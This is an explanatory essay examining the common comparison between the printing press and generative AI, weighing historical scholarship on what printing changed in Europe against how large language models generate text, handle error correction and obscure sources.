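# The comparison between the printing press and generative AI, and its limits

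## The comparison and the argument it makes

Since 2023, politicians, company heads and scholars have compared generative AI with the printing press that Johannes Gutenberg built in Mainz around 1450. Generative AI systems learn patterns from large bodies of existing material and use them to produce new text, images or other content. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People mostly use the comparison to predict that generative AI will change what people know and whom they believe, much as printing did in Europe. This is an argument by analogy, which infers that because two things are alike in some respects, what was true of the first will be true of the second.

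### Press and model

In Gutenberg's shop, each letter was a separate piece of metal with the character raised in mirror image on one end. A compositor arranged the pieces into lines and the lines into a page. A pressman inked the page and pressed a sheet of paper against it for each copy, and afterwards the compositor took the page apart and reused the letters. Setting a page took far longer than printing another copy, so each copy cost less as the print run grew. Copies from one setting were also nearly identical, whereas a scribe repeated the errors in the manuscript he was copying and added a few. According to Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, presses had spread throughout Europe by 1500, and in the fifty years up to then printers made as many books as scribes had in the previous thousand.

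A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text. Its developers run an enormous body of writing through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its replies, makes the model answer questions. It composes each answer by picking a next word, adding it to the text and repeating, instead of retrieving a stored reply. Picking a word usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Many products now also let the model search the web and attach links, which ChatGPT did not do in early 2023.

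### How the comparison reached AI

Writers were comparing digital media to print long before ChatGPT. Graham (2016), in *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, found the comparison in sources ranging from book jackets to communications scholarship. Dewar's 1998 RAND paper is an unusually careful example. Dewar argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium and that its effects on Europe followed from that. Networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium, so they should bring changes of similar breadth and depth. Dewar expected the changes to be dramatic, unintended consequences to dominate intended ones, and the full effects to take decades to see. Dewar therefore recommended that governments leave the internet unregulated and experiment with policy, but called the argument "speculation of the highest order" and warned that the parallels did not show that the network era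 would run the same course.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, compared AI with the printing press in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He had been alarmed by a conference talk about a program that taught itself the board game Go, and his main examples are game-playing machines, driverless cars and Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that made racist remarks instead. Kissinger ranked printing as the technical advance that "most altered the course of modern history", because it let empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine. He concluded that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, whereas the present age has produced a technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, took the essay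 to suggest, at first glance, that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was overtaking the philosophy beneath it.

The two passages about printing are not entirely consistent. In the earlier one, the press brings about the Age of Reason, but in the later one it spreads ideas that philosophers already had. Historians have argued over which account is right since at least Elizabeth Eisenstein's 1979 work, and anyone who wants to predict AI's effects from those of the press has to take a side.

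Kissinger returned to the subject on 24 February 2023, this time with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their Wall Street Journal op-ed, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, is the fullest early statement of the comparison with generative AI.

Three months later the comparison reached the US Senate. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people and led to greater liberty, or like the atom bomb. He did not think anyone in the room knew, and said the answer was partly up to the senators and the American people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, returned to the comparison later in the hearing, in his opening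 statement. "We think it can be a printing press moment," he said, adding that people would have to work together to make it one. Both men treated the press as an outcome that good choices might bring about, and neither was predicting much. Some quotation sites, including Quotewise, wrongly attribute Hawley's question to Altman, which makes it look as though Altman had publicly asked whether his own product was like a bomb.

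*Crossed Wires* (Sidley, 2026), a newspaper column of October 2026, still uses the phrase, applying "Gutenberg moments" in the plural to AI and several other technologies at once. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), a magazine interview, Ada Palmer, a historian of early modern Europe, recalls people in Silicon Valley asking whether they are so special as to have had six such revolutions, ten years apart. Palmer answers that there has been only one, the computer, and that generative AI is its latest stage, much as pamphlets and newspapers were later stages of print. Altman took a similar view of technology in general at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, calling its history "one long technological revolution". If Palmer is right, anyone testing the comparison should look at the decades of evidence on what personal computers, the internet and social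 media have already done.

### The op-ed's argument

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher begin their Wall Street Journal piece by likening generative AI to the printing press, but most of the piece is about how the two differ.

1. Printing let scholars replicate and share one another's findings quickly. The scientific method grew out of this, and with it a kind of knowledge that people built up step by step and could test and teach at each step.
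2. Generative AI will unsettle human thinking on a scale that nothing since printing has matched.
3. But it "reverses that process". Printing caused a profusion of human thought. The new technology achieves its "distillation", meaning that it condenses a great many texts into one answer. (Machine-learning engineers use the same word for something else.)
4. Nobody can follow how the model got from the texts to the answer, and the answer arrives without sources or an identifiable author.
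5. People can therefore gain knowledge without understanding. In Enlightenment science the two advanced together, and now they separate.
6. A society in this position needs new grounds for trusting what it reads. Without them it may end up obeying an authority whose reasoning it cannot inspect, with a few people in control of the machines.

Step 2 is the only step that claims a likeness to printing, and it concerns only size. The warning in step 6 depends on steps 3 to 5, which all concern difference. Without the reversal, the op-ed would have no distinctive conclusion, only the claim that something big is coming. This is easy to miss because people often cite the op-ed for the likeness, and its headline promises an intellectual revolution. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The New Human Machine World* (2023) did reproduce the most important passage, where the op-ed places the essential difference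 between the two ages in cognition, not in technology.

Step 3 of the argument seems too strong. The full phrase in the Wall Street Journal is "distillation and elaboration", and elaboration produces more text. The authors also worry about machine-written advertisements flooding people's inboxes. So AI increases the amount of text, as the press did. But it may have the opposite effect on a single reader, who gets one answer where a library would have offered several books that disagree.

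Step 4 treats two problems as one. The first is that ChatGPT gave no sources, or false ones. When the authors asked it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it gave one real title with the wrong date and invented the other five. That was a fair test of the product in early 2023, but a system that searches the web can greatly reduce this problem. The second is that even the people who build the model have little insight into how it works internally. Adding links to its answers doesn't address this, and step 5 depends on this second problem for the split between knowledge and understanding to last. Experiments would be needed to show whether people who rely on such answers understand less, and none were available in February 2023.

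### Four claims in one comparison

People use the comparison with the printing press to make at least four claims about AI, often in a single sentence, and evidence for one claim may not support the others.

The simplest claim in the comparison is that generative AI will have a very large effect. Hawley made this claim before mentioning the printing press, and it is the part of the comparison that Kissinger and his co-authors accept outright. It leaves open whether the effect will be good, and for whom.

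The comparison is also used to claim that AI will spread knowledge. Hawley's question refers to the press in this sense, and Altman's answer presumably does too. The art historian Sonja Drimmer has little patience with this claim. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025) presents it as a school-test analogy in which the printing press is to "democratized knowledge" as AI is to a row of question marks. Drimmer observes that boosters rarely fill in the last term and usually just suggest it will be something comparably good. Drimmer also thinks the historical claim that the press democratized knowledge is false.

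A different claim is that old institutions will lose authority. Dewar reports that Carl Builder, a RAND colleague, argued that information technology could weaken the nation-state much as printing had helped weaken the Catholic Church. Kissinger's 2018 essay describes reason replacing faith. But loss of authority does not accompany the spread of knowledge as neatly as the story of Luther suggests. The 2023 op-ed describes authority leaving one group and concentrating in another.

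The last claim is that a long period of disorder lies ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen makes it in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Cowen credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, but counts the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao against it. (On this account, Hawley's choice between press and bomb is less clear-cut than it sounded, since the press also contributed to deaths.) Cowen writes that anyone redoing history would still take the press "in a heartbeat", and that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. Cowen's main lesson, though, is that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring, so nobody can foresee where AI will lead either.

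These last two thoughts are in tension. If the consequences are as hidden as Cowen says, it is hard to see how he could judge their balance. The best reply on his behalf is probably that he can judge it from a track record, without forecasting particular consequences. Fire alarmed people, and the press might have too, but both were worth having. That track record is rather short, though, and Cowen picked both examples knowing how they had turned out.

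### What would make the analogy a good one

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard form philosophers use for this kind of argument: a source S resembles a target T in some known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion is never certain, but the argument may make it probable to some degree, or may show only that the idea deserves a closer look. By saying "can be," Altman claims only that the idea deserves a closer look, while someone who says that AI *will* break the authority of universities or governments claims much more.

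Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge such an argument, because many of them are irrelevant. Dewar openly relied on a count, reasoning that the more parallels there were between print and networks, the likelier it was that the effects would carry over. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they might have inhabitants too. Whether more likenesses of that sort would strengthen his case depends on whether any of them have to do with life.

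In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse described analogies using two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations link matching features of the two cases, such as the Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations connect features within one case, such as any link between having a moon and supporting life. For Hesse, a good analogy needs observable likenesses between the cases, and these must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. The target must also not turn out to lack any essential property or cause found in the source. Physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. The analogy failed Hesse's test when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of flow.

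Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, but his argument was still reasonable. Bartha also objects that which properties count as essential depends on the conclusion being argued for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers two conditions instead. The first, which Bartha calls prior association, is that the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature in the source. The second is that there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target, and it is critical only if it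 involves whatever produced the result, which rules out differences such as presses using ink and chatbots using electricity.

Franklin could recommend an experiment, and did, but people who argue from the press can't really do the same. Europe went through the arrival of printing only once, alongside many other changes, so they have no set of similar cases to rely on and must base the connection on an account of causes. In this form, the press argument has two premises and a prediction.

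- **Historical premise:** printing had a certain effect on Europe, and had it because of a certain feature.
- **Likeness premise:** generative AI has that feature, or something that does the same work, and no critical disanalogy stands in the way.
- **Prediction:** generative AI will have that effect, or one like it.

Each of the four claims applies this form to a different effect and needs its own feature to go with that effect. For the spread of knowledge, the columns are roughly as follows.

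| | Printing (source) | Generative AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Each copy of a text costs far less | Each written answer costs far less |
| Difference | Many readers hold matching copies | Each reader may get a different reply |
| Difference | The reader gets whole texts | The reader gets a condensed answer, often of unclear origin |
| Effect | Knowledge spreads and accumulates | To be inferred |

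The argument depends on the vertical relation in the middle column. If knowledge accumulated because texts became cheap, the differences are harmless and the prediction looks fairly good. If it accumulated because scholars in different cities could consult and correct the same page, as Eisenstein held, the first difference is critical, and cheap answers might spread widely without building a body of knowledge.

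The Wall Street Journal op-ed doesn't fit this form of the argument well. It rejects the likeness premise, on the grounds that AI reverses what printing did, but still predicts an effect of the same size. If printing shook Europe because it multiplied texts, that gives no reason to expect an equal upheaval from a technology that does the opposite. The prediction needs a broader historical premise, something like the claim that any great change in how a society makes and passes on knowledge will shake that society, whichever way the change runs. That may well be true, but printing is only one instance of it.

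## The historical premise: what printing changed in Europe

When Elizabeth Eisenstein began to study the effects of printing, she found that historians agreed they were important but did not say what they were. Her answer, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), is still the one that other historians defend or attack. The book is narrower than its reputation suggests. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) notes that she kept to a few regions of Western Europe and to the professional elite who read Latin. She wanted to know how printing changed the way scholars communicated, not how it changed life for everyone else.

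### Eisenstein's mechanisms

Eisenstein described six mechanisms by which printing changed Europe. Wider dissemination let scholars who would once have travelled between libraries compare several books side by side and notice where they disagreed. Standardization let readers in Kraków and Paris discuss the same diagram on the same page. Printers also reorganized texts, adding title pages, page numbers and alphabetical indexes to attract buyers, and indexing a book exposed where its contents were muddled. Correction became cumulative because printers could use the next edition to fix errors that readers had reported. Printing many copies helped preserve texts, since fire and damp seldom reached all of them. Lastly, reinforcement made anything that many books repeated, including prejudices, hard to dislodge.

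Eisenstein calls print's power to preserve texts "typographical fixity". Print keeps a text in many matching copies, so later scholars can build on it. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Typographical disfixity*, she calls this fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

Astronomical tables show how the mechanisms worked together. In 1400 an astronomer calculated Jupiter's position on a given night from the Alfonsine Tables, which scholars in Toledo had compiled for the king of Castile in the thirteenth century. Scribes made many errors in copying such tables. Readers can often correct a wrong word because the sentence makes no sense, but a wrong digit looks just like a right one. So when a prediction failed, the astronomer could not easily tell whether the theory or his copy was at fault.

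A Venetian printer issued the Alfonsine Tables in 1483. Printers, like scribes, got digits wrong, but the same mistake usually appeared throughout a print run, so a reader who caught one could warn all the others, and printers could publish a list of errata. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published new tables based on Copernicus. Twelve years later Tycho Brahe, a sixteen-year-old Danish student in Leipzig, checked both sets against the sky as Jupiter passed Saturn. The old tables were off by about a month and the new ones by a few days. Eisenstein was interested in the fact that a student could own two rival sets, compiled three centuries apart, and compare them. Tycho spent much of his life remeasuring the planets' positions, and Johannes Kepler used the measurements for tables he published in 1627. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi, in Paris, watched Mercury cross the sun on the day Kepler had predicted.

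Printing alone does not explain Tycho's measurements. He also needed large instruments and a Danish king willing to pay for them. Eisenstein would have agreed, since her title, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, presents the press as one agent among others. According to Williams, she rejected single-cause explanations, and in a 1977 lecture she said only that printing ought to count among the causes of the Reformation and of modern science. Critics still thought she overstated her case. Anthony Grafton, in a 1980 review excerpted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, complained that she had relied on other historians instead of archives and had played down how far a text could circulate in stable form before print.

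### Who made print reliable

Adrian Johns went further in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), using Tycho as his example. Tycho had his own press and paper mill. According to The Austin Chronicle, he escaped the pirated and corrupted editions that plagued Galileo and other authors by controlling every step from writing to distribution. On this view, Tycho's books stayed fixed because he went to great trouble to keep them that way. Johns wrote that "printing put to use in particular ways" is what preserves a text.

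As further evidence, he cites the 1623 First Folio of Shakespeare's plays, no two copies of which are alike, because the printers corrected pages during the run and bound old sheets with new ones. Piracy was rampant, and buyers could not reliably tell a good edition from a bad one by looking at it. They therefore had to rely on people to judge whether a book could be trusted. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the argument, different printers and booksellers developed different ways of vouching for a book, and guilds and readers also helped decide what to believe.

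Transport costs lend some support to Johns's argument. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain that cost as much to carry and insure as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. Printers in distant towns therefore often reset a popular work instead of importing it. Each resetting could introduce new errors, so readers in two cities might not have had the same page in front of them.

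Eisenstein and Johns debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein said that they agreed more than some reviewers had noticed, but that Johns skipped over hundreds of years and conflated fifteenth-century print shops with nineteenth-century industrial printing. Johns replied that they agreed on the main point, the great importance of print, and that he meant to supplement her book, although he thought its faults were hard to fix from within her approach.

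According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field believe that Johns discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Stallybrass disagrees and thinks its main argument is stronger than Eisenstein made it. The majority's verdict does seem too harsh. Johns established that a press alone does not produce reliable texts. To show that printing made no difference to reliability, he would have needed to compare printed books with manuscripts of the same works, and evidence of piracy among printers does not provide that comparison. A pirated edition may be full of mistakes, but it also adds several hundred copies that somebody can check against the original. Eisenstein established that this kind of checking became far easier, though her argument was weaker whenever she wrote as if it would happen by itself.

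### Evidence from cities

Economists have tried to measure the effects of the press by comparing towns that had one with towns that did not. These comparisons are hard to interpret because printers chose where to settle. If they picked towns that were already about to thrive, the towns' later success is not evidence of printing's effects.

Dittmar addressed this problem by using distance from Mainz. The recipe for casting durable metal type was a trade secret, and most of the men who knew it had trained with Gutenberg's associates or their apprentices, so presses spread outward from Mainz in roughly circular waves. If being near Mainz affected a town's growth only by bringing it a press sooner, then any difference in growth associated with distance must come from printing. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

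Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than cities without one, and the gap stayed about as large after Dittmar controlled for ports, universities, capitals and other city characteristics. The cities with presses had not grown significantly faster in the previous century. When Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether a city had a press, the estimated advantage rose to 78 points, but its margin of error runs from almost nothing to a threefold difference in size. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg produced no such result, which gives some support to the use of Mainz.

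Nearly all of the advantage went to ports. Inland, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dittmar suggests that merchants with access to cheap shipping gained most from the bookkeeping guides and commercial arithmetic textbooks that presses printed, the first of these textbooks at Treviso in 1478. This is plausible, though it rests on only 16 ports with presses and 29 without. Population is also a stand-in for prosperity, and economists have found no evidence that printing raised overall productivity or income per head.

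Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, applied the same instrument to the Reformation and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the working version, Rubin (2011) estimated the effect at 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. An early peak makes sense if cheap pamphlets helped Luther's ideas spread and political conditions later determined where they lasted.

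In the raw data, cities with presses were *less* likely to turn Protestant, probably because printers settled in large towns where the Church was a good customer. With ordinary statistical controls the effect becomes positive, but it is only 9 points in 1560 and 11 in 1600, and it is unclear in 1530, when it should have been strongest. The larger figures therefore depend on using distance from Mainz as an instrument, and that distance may have mattered for reasons other than printing. The archbishop of Mainz had licensed the sale of indulgences that Luther attacked in 1517, and people living nearby may have had their own grievance against him. Rubin did check that distance from Mainz did not predict a town's status or religious standing beforehand. He also found no relation between that distance and city growth in the sixteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with Dittmar's 78 points.

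Historians have long accepted that books played a crucial part in Luther's Germany. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern holds for the rest of Europe. Rubin's method cannot settle this because Spain, Italy and England each had a single religion, leaving no variation to explain.

*How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) is the third study to use this instrument. It draws on nearly 50,000 biographies, most of them of people with pages in more than 15 language editions of Wikipedia. Cities that adopted printing early were the birthplaces of more famous scientists and artists. The estimate for political leaders was also positive but not statistically significant, so the contrast between the groups is less firm than it looks. A bigger concern, which the researchers share, is that their data record fame. Printing may have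 produced more scientists, or it may have helped later generations remember those who already existed. This question is essential to Eisenstein's thesis, and it cannot be settled by counting biographies.

Print also spread false ideas. In 1487 a Dominican inquisitor, Heinrich Kramer, published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual that told magistrates how to find, interrogate and convict witches. Printers issued another thirteen editions by 1520 and fifteen more between 1574 and 1620. Sociologists who studied witch trials in 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679 found that cities began holding them after printers published such manuals, and that trials in one city encouraged trials in its neighbours. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

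The timing is a problem for any simple version of this story. According to Leeson and Russ's *Witch Trials* (2018), 60 per cent of the accused were tried between 1560 and 1630, a period that began more than seventy years after Kramer's first edition. The sociologists expect a delay, because magistrates had to absorb a new theory and then see others act on it. But printers reissue what sells, so the later editions may have been as much a result of the panic as a cause. Leeson and Russ attribute the trials to competition between Catholics and Protestants for followers. Even if the manuals explain only part of the persecution, they are a good example of what Eisenstein calls reinforcement, in this case of a falsehood.

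### The popular version

Gutenberg did badly out of his printing press. Fourie recounts in *What is an Incunabulum?* that he lost his workshop to his creditor and business partner. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Ada Palmer says that Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven in a small landlocked town and went bankrupt, as did the bank that seized his press. Some of this is hard to reconcile with the historical record. In March 1455 the future Pope Pius II wrote that the Bibles had found buyers before the printers had finished them, and Johann Fust, the creditor, went on to run a successful printing firm.

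Palmer's larger point, that printers needed a way to reach readers in other towns, holds up better. A printer had to pay for all the paper and labour for an edition before selling a copy, and few towns had enough buyers for a whole edition. In Venice, a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty ships' captains, and printers later swapped stock at book fairs. Palmer thinks printers were not making money until the 1490s. A full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, according to Dittmar, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. The textbook *Revolutions in Communication* (2023) says that every European city had a press by 1480, which cannot be right.

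Drimmer uses facts of this kind against the slogan that the press "democratized knowledge". Printed books could have an effect only if people made the paper, roads and boats carried the books, and people could read them. German businessmen would hardly have invested so much in a product without a market, so a reading public must have existed before the press did. Drimmer also objects to the word "democratized", because democracy concerns political representation rather than selling more of a commodity, and to the word "knowledge", because much of what printers sold was not knowledge.

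The complaint about "democratized" is a little literal, since most people who use the word just mean that something became cheap enough for many to own. Printing did a good deal to democratize books in that sense, as their price fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. The point about readers is stronger. Print met an existing demand, then enlarged it through cheap schoolbooks. This process was slower than the slogan implies, and it depended on schools and workshops as much as on the press.

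In *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna aimed at Eric Schmidt and Tyler Cowen among others, William Benzon grants that the press was important for spreading thought but denies that it was an intellectual catalyst. Benzon gives that role to calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the thirteenth century. He argues that because anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same answer, calculation taught people to think of a world that works the same way whoever is looking. In his account, this and new machinery led to the idea of a clockwork universe and so to experimental science.

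This is a fair objection to skipping from Gutenberg straight to Voltaire, but it is less convincing as a rival explanation. The numerals had been in Europe for about four hundred years before Newton, and that delay needs explaining. Printed arithmetics like the one from Treviso may be part of the answer, since they taught these procedures to many people who would never have met them in a manuscript. Benzon's catalyst therefore seems to have needed the press. Eisenstein also thought print did more than distribute texts. By having two sets of tables together, for instance, Tycho learned something that neither set contained.

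East Asia is the strongest counterexample to the idea that printing has effects by itself. Chinese printers were using carved woodblocks by the eighth century, and Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Korean monks printed a book with metal type in 1377, some seventy years before Gutenberg. Woodblocks nevertheless remained the normal method in China until the nineteenth century, partly because a full set of type for the thousands of Chinese characters is enormous. Publishers could also store the carved blocks and print a few copies as customers wanted them, which avoided the unsold stock that ruined some European printers.

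Printing gave China a large book trade, but it led to nothing like the Reformation. The state printed the Confucian classics, and candidates for the civil service bought and memorised them, so print probably strengthened established learning more than it disturbed it. The comparison with Europe is imperfect because the technique, script and political setting all differed. Still, plentiful, nearly identical texts helped to support authority in China for centuries, so it is hard to argue that such texts must undermine it.

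### The claims that survive

Nobody seriously disputes that printing made books cheaper and far more numerous. Estimates vary widely, from nearly eight million books by 1500 (Rubin, citing Eisenstein) to 20 million (Fourie). It is reasonably safe to say that cheap print sped up the early Reformation in German-speaking lands, where statistical work agrees with what historians had concluded from the pamphlets, though the exact percentages are much less certain. Printing probably helped some trading cities grow, but how much it helped is very uncertain.

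The claim about science matters most for the comparison with AI, because Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher began from it in 2023. It holds only in a conditional form. Knowledge accumulated faster where scholars in different places could consult much the same text, and where printers, editors and readers found its mistakes and published corrections. The evidence is mostly case histories like Tycho's, since no one has measured the effect across cities. Cheap copies alone would not have been enough, since the *Malleus* also circulated in many cheap copies without advancing knowledge.

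## The likeness premise: copying texts and generating them

A printing press copies an existing text, whereas a large language model composes a new one. How much this difference weakens the analogy depends on why printing mattered. If printing mattered to science because scholars could consult and correct a shared text, the likeness premise holds only if generative AI supports something similar.

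### Models as a cultural technology

The best case for likeness comes from Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science. They think large models let people use what other people have learned, as writing, print and library catalogues do, and that it is a mistake to see the models as minds in the making. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the article's four authors, defines cultural technology more sharply in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). All technologies pass from person to person, but a cultural technology changes how people pass things on. This definition includes printing and sound recording but not steam engines.

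The case rests on where a model's output comes from. People wrote the text it learns from, tens of thousands of workers rate its replies, and users steer it with their questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect consulting thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to market prices. A price sums up a great deal about how people make and use a product, so a buyer doesn't need to know the details.

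This is the kind of likeness that Hesse and Bartha ask for, because it concerns how knowledge travels between people, and printing affected astronomy by changing that. But we can predict little from it alone. Farrell and colleagues point out that a new cultural technology may have limited effects, giving Wikipedia as an example, and they don't know whether large models will matter as much as print did.

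Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, restates the case with more emphasis on markets and bureaucracies than on print. Its main concept is coarse-graining, which means describing something complicated by a few of its features and ignoring the rest. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago used broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers who felt cheated found it hard to explain how. On this view, a language model is a coarse-graining of a huge body of text. A press reproduces the whole page, so even the best account of what models and print have in common includes a large difference between them.

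### Fixity

Suppose a printer issues 1,000 copies of a book with one wrong figure on page 40. All 1,000 readers have the same mistake in front of them. Now suppose 1,000 people put a question to a chatbot that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. About 50 of them get a wrong answer, each in different words, and the other 950 get a right one. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The chatbot misinforms far fewer people than the book, but its mistakes are harder to correct. If anyone who meets a mistake has a 1 per cent chance of noticing it, the probability that at least one of the book's 1,000 readers notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99 per cent. That reader can publish a correction that names the page and serves everybody. Of the 50 people who got wrong answers from the chatbot, an average of 0.5 will notice. A correction from one of them would apply to an answer nobody else has seen,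 so the other users still couldn't tell whether their own answers were wrong.

The example is a little unfair to chatbots, because it treats their mistakes as unrelated. If many wrong answers come from one misconception in the training text, a critic can name that misconception. The developer can also change the model for everyone at once, which no printer could do with copies already sold. Farrell and Shalizi note that companies retrain their largest models only at long intervals because of the cost, though they can change a model's hidden instructions quickly. But neither change helps people who already got a wrong answer, unless somebody tells them.

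Publishers still rely on fixity. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* describes how New York University Press withdrew an entire edition of a book by C. W. Howell over one quotation. Howell had mistaken a passage in a court ruling for the words of Michael Behe, a defender of intelligent design. The press knew that every copy contained the error, so it could withdraw them all.

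A model's output becomes fixed in the same way once somebody publishes it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. This is the cumulative correction that Eisenstein described, applied quickly to text that no human wrote. It is therefore private answers that lack fixity, which seriously weakens the comparison with print only to the extent that people consult those answers instead of published texts.

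### Provenance

Correcting a claim is also easier when readers can find out where it came from. In *AI is (not) the new*, Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) examine this difference in detail. They complain that people who compare AI to the press rarely specify which property they are comparing, and recommend asking where a technology acts, on what principle it works there, and through what mechanism.

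Card catalogues and search engines work differently, but both help people find things by pointing to them. A language model does the same job by inferring a probable answer from patterns across its training text, so the user gets a finished answer instead of directions to a source. When readers use an index to find a sentence by Jane Austen and a Reddit post on the same theme, they can judge each by the signs of its origin. A model can turn both into the same smooth prose, without those signs.

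Qadri and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the encyclopedia. An encyclopedia also condenses a field, but its editors and contributors are named, and critics could argue with Diderot about what he had left out. A model's answer mostly reflects what was common in its training text, adjusted by later training, and nobody in particular has judged it to be true. A user who asks only once sees no sign that the next answer might contradict the first.

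The paper then separates structural consequences, which follow from a technology's mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions choose. For printing, it counts identical copies as structural and the division of the Catholic Church as contingent, because the division also needed translators and supportive princes. For generative AI, it counts the loss of provenance as structural and concludes that citation tools cannot restore the provenance already lost when the model blended its sources. Qadri and colleagues accept that the loss is only partial when a system fetches documents before it answers, but the user still reads a rewritten blend.

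Qadri and colleagues' printing example is shaky. Johns's evidence on the First Folio suggests that printers had to work hard to make identical copies, so a consequence that looks built in may be partly a matter of choice. The same could be true of provenance. Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds of consequence is contestable, and one of their remedies, a model that only searches and summarises a fixed database that people can audit, is close to a very strict citation tool.

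Farrell and Shalizi also disagree that the sources can no longer be identified. They argue that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace an answer back to individual documents. The method estimates how much the answer would have changed if a given document had been given more weight in training. This is useful to researchers, but ordinary users lack that access, and a document that influenced an answer may not support it.

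A small test of ChatGPT gives some evidence on what citations can do. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked it questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current products, but the type of failure is more informative. The papers were real, and a reader who clicked through could have found the retraction. For that reader the citation did restore provenance, so Qadri and colleagues overstate their case. Gu was worried about people who read the answer and never click, and analyzing the mechanism can't show how many people do that.

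### Variety

The investor Daniel Gross thinks language models are almost the opposite of the printing press. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross on the printing press and GPT*, he calls the model a kind of "anti-book", because books spread ideas and persuade people, while a model reduces ideas to very short summaries. Kissinger and his co-authors drew much the same contrast, but they feared that readers would defer to those summaries. Gross instead expects a blunt summary to show readers how an ideology fits together and how much of it they had accepted without noticing, which he calls "a kind of Reformation in reverse".

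Both views assume that condensing leaves people with a narrower range of things to read. There is some reason to expect this. Farrell and colleagues explain that training makes a model match its text well on average, so it is most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare ones. They worry that this could make culture more uniform, but they also suggest that people could have several models with different perspectives debate one another. Ted Underwood goes further in *A more interesting upside of AI*, imagining models trained on different languages, genres and historical periods, which scholars could compare to map different ways of thinking.

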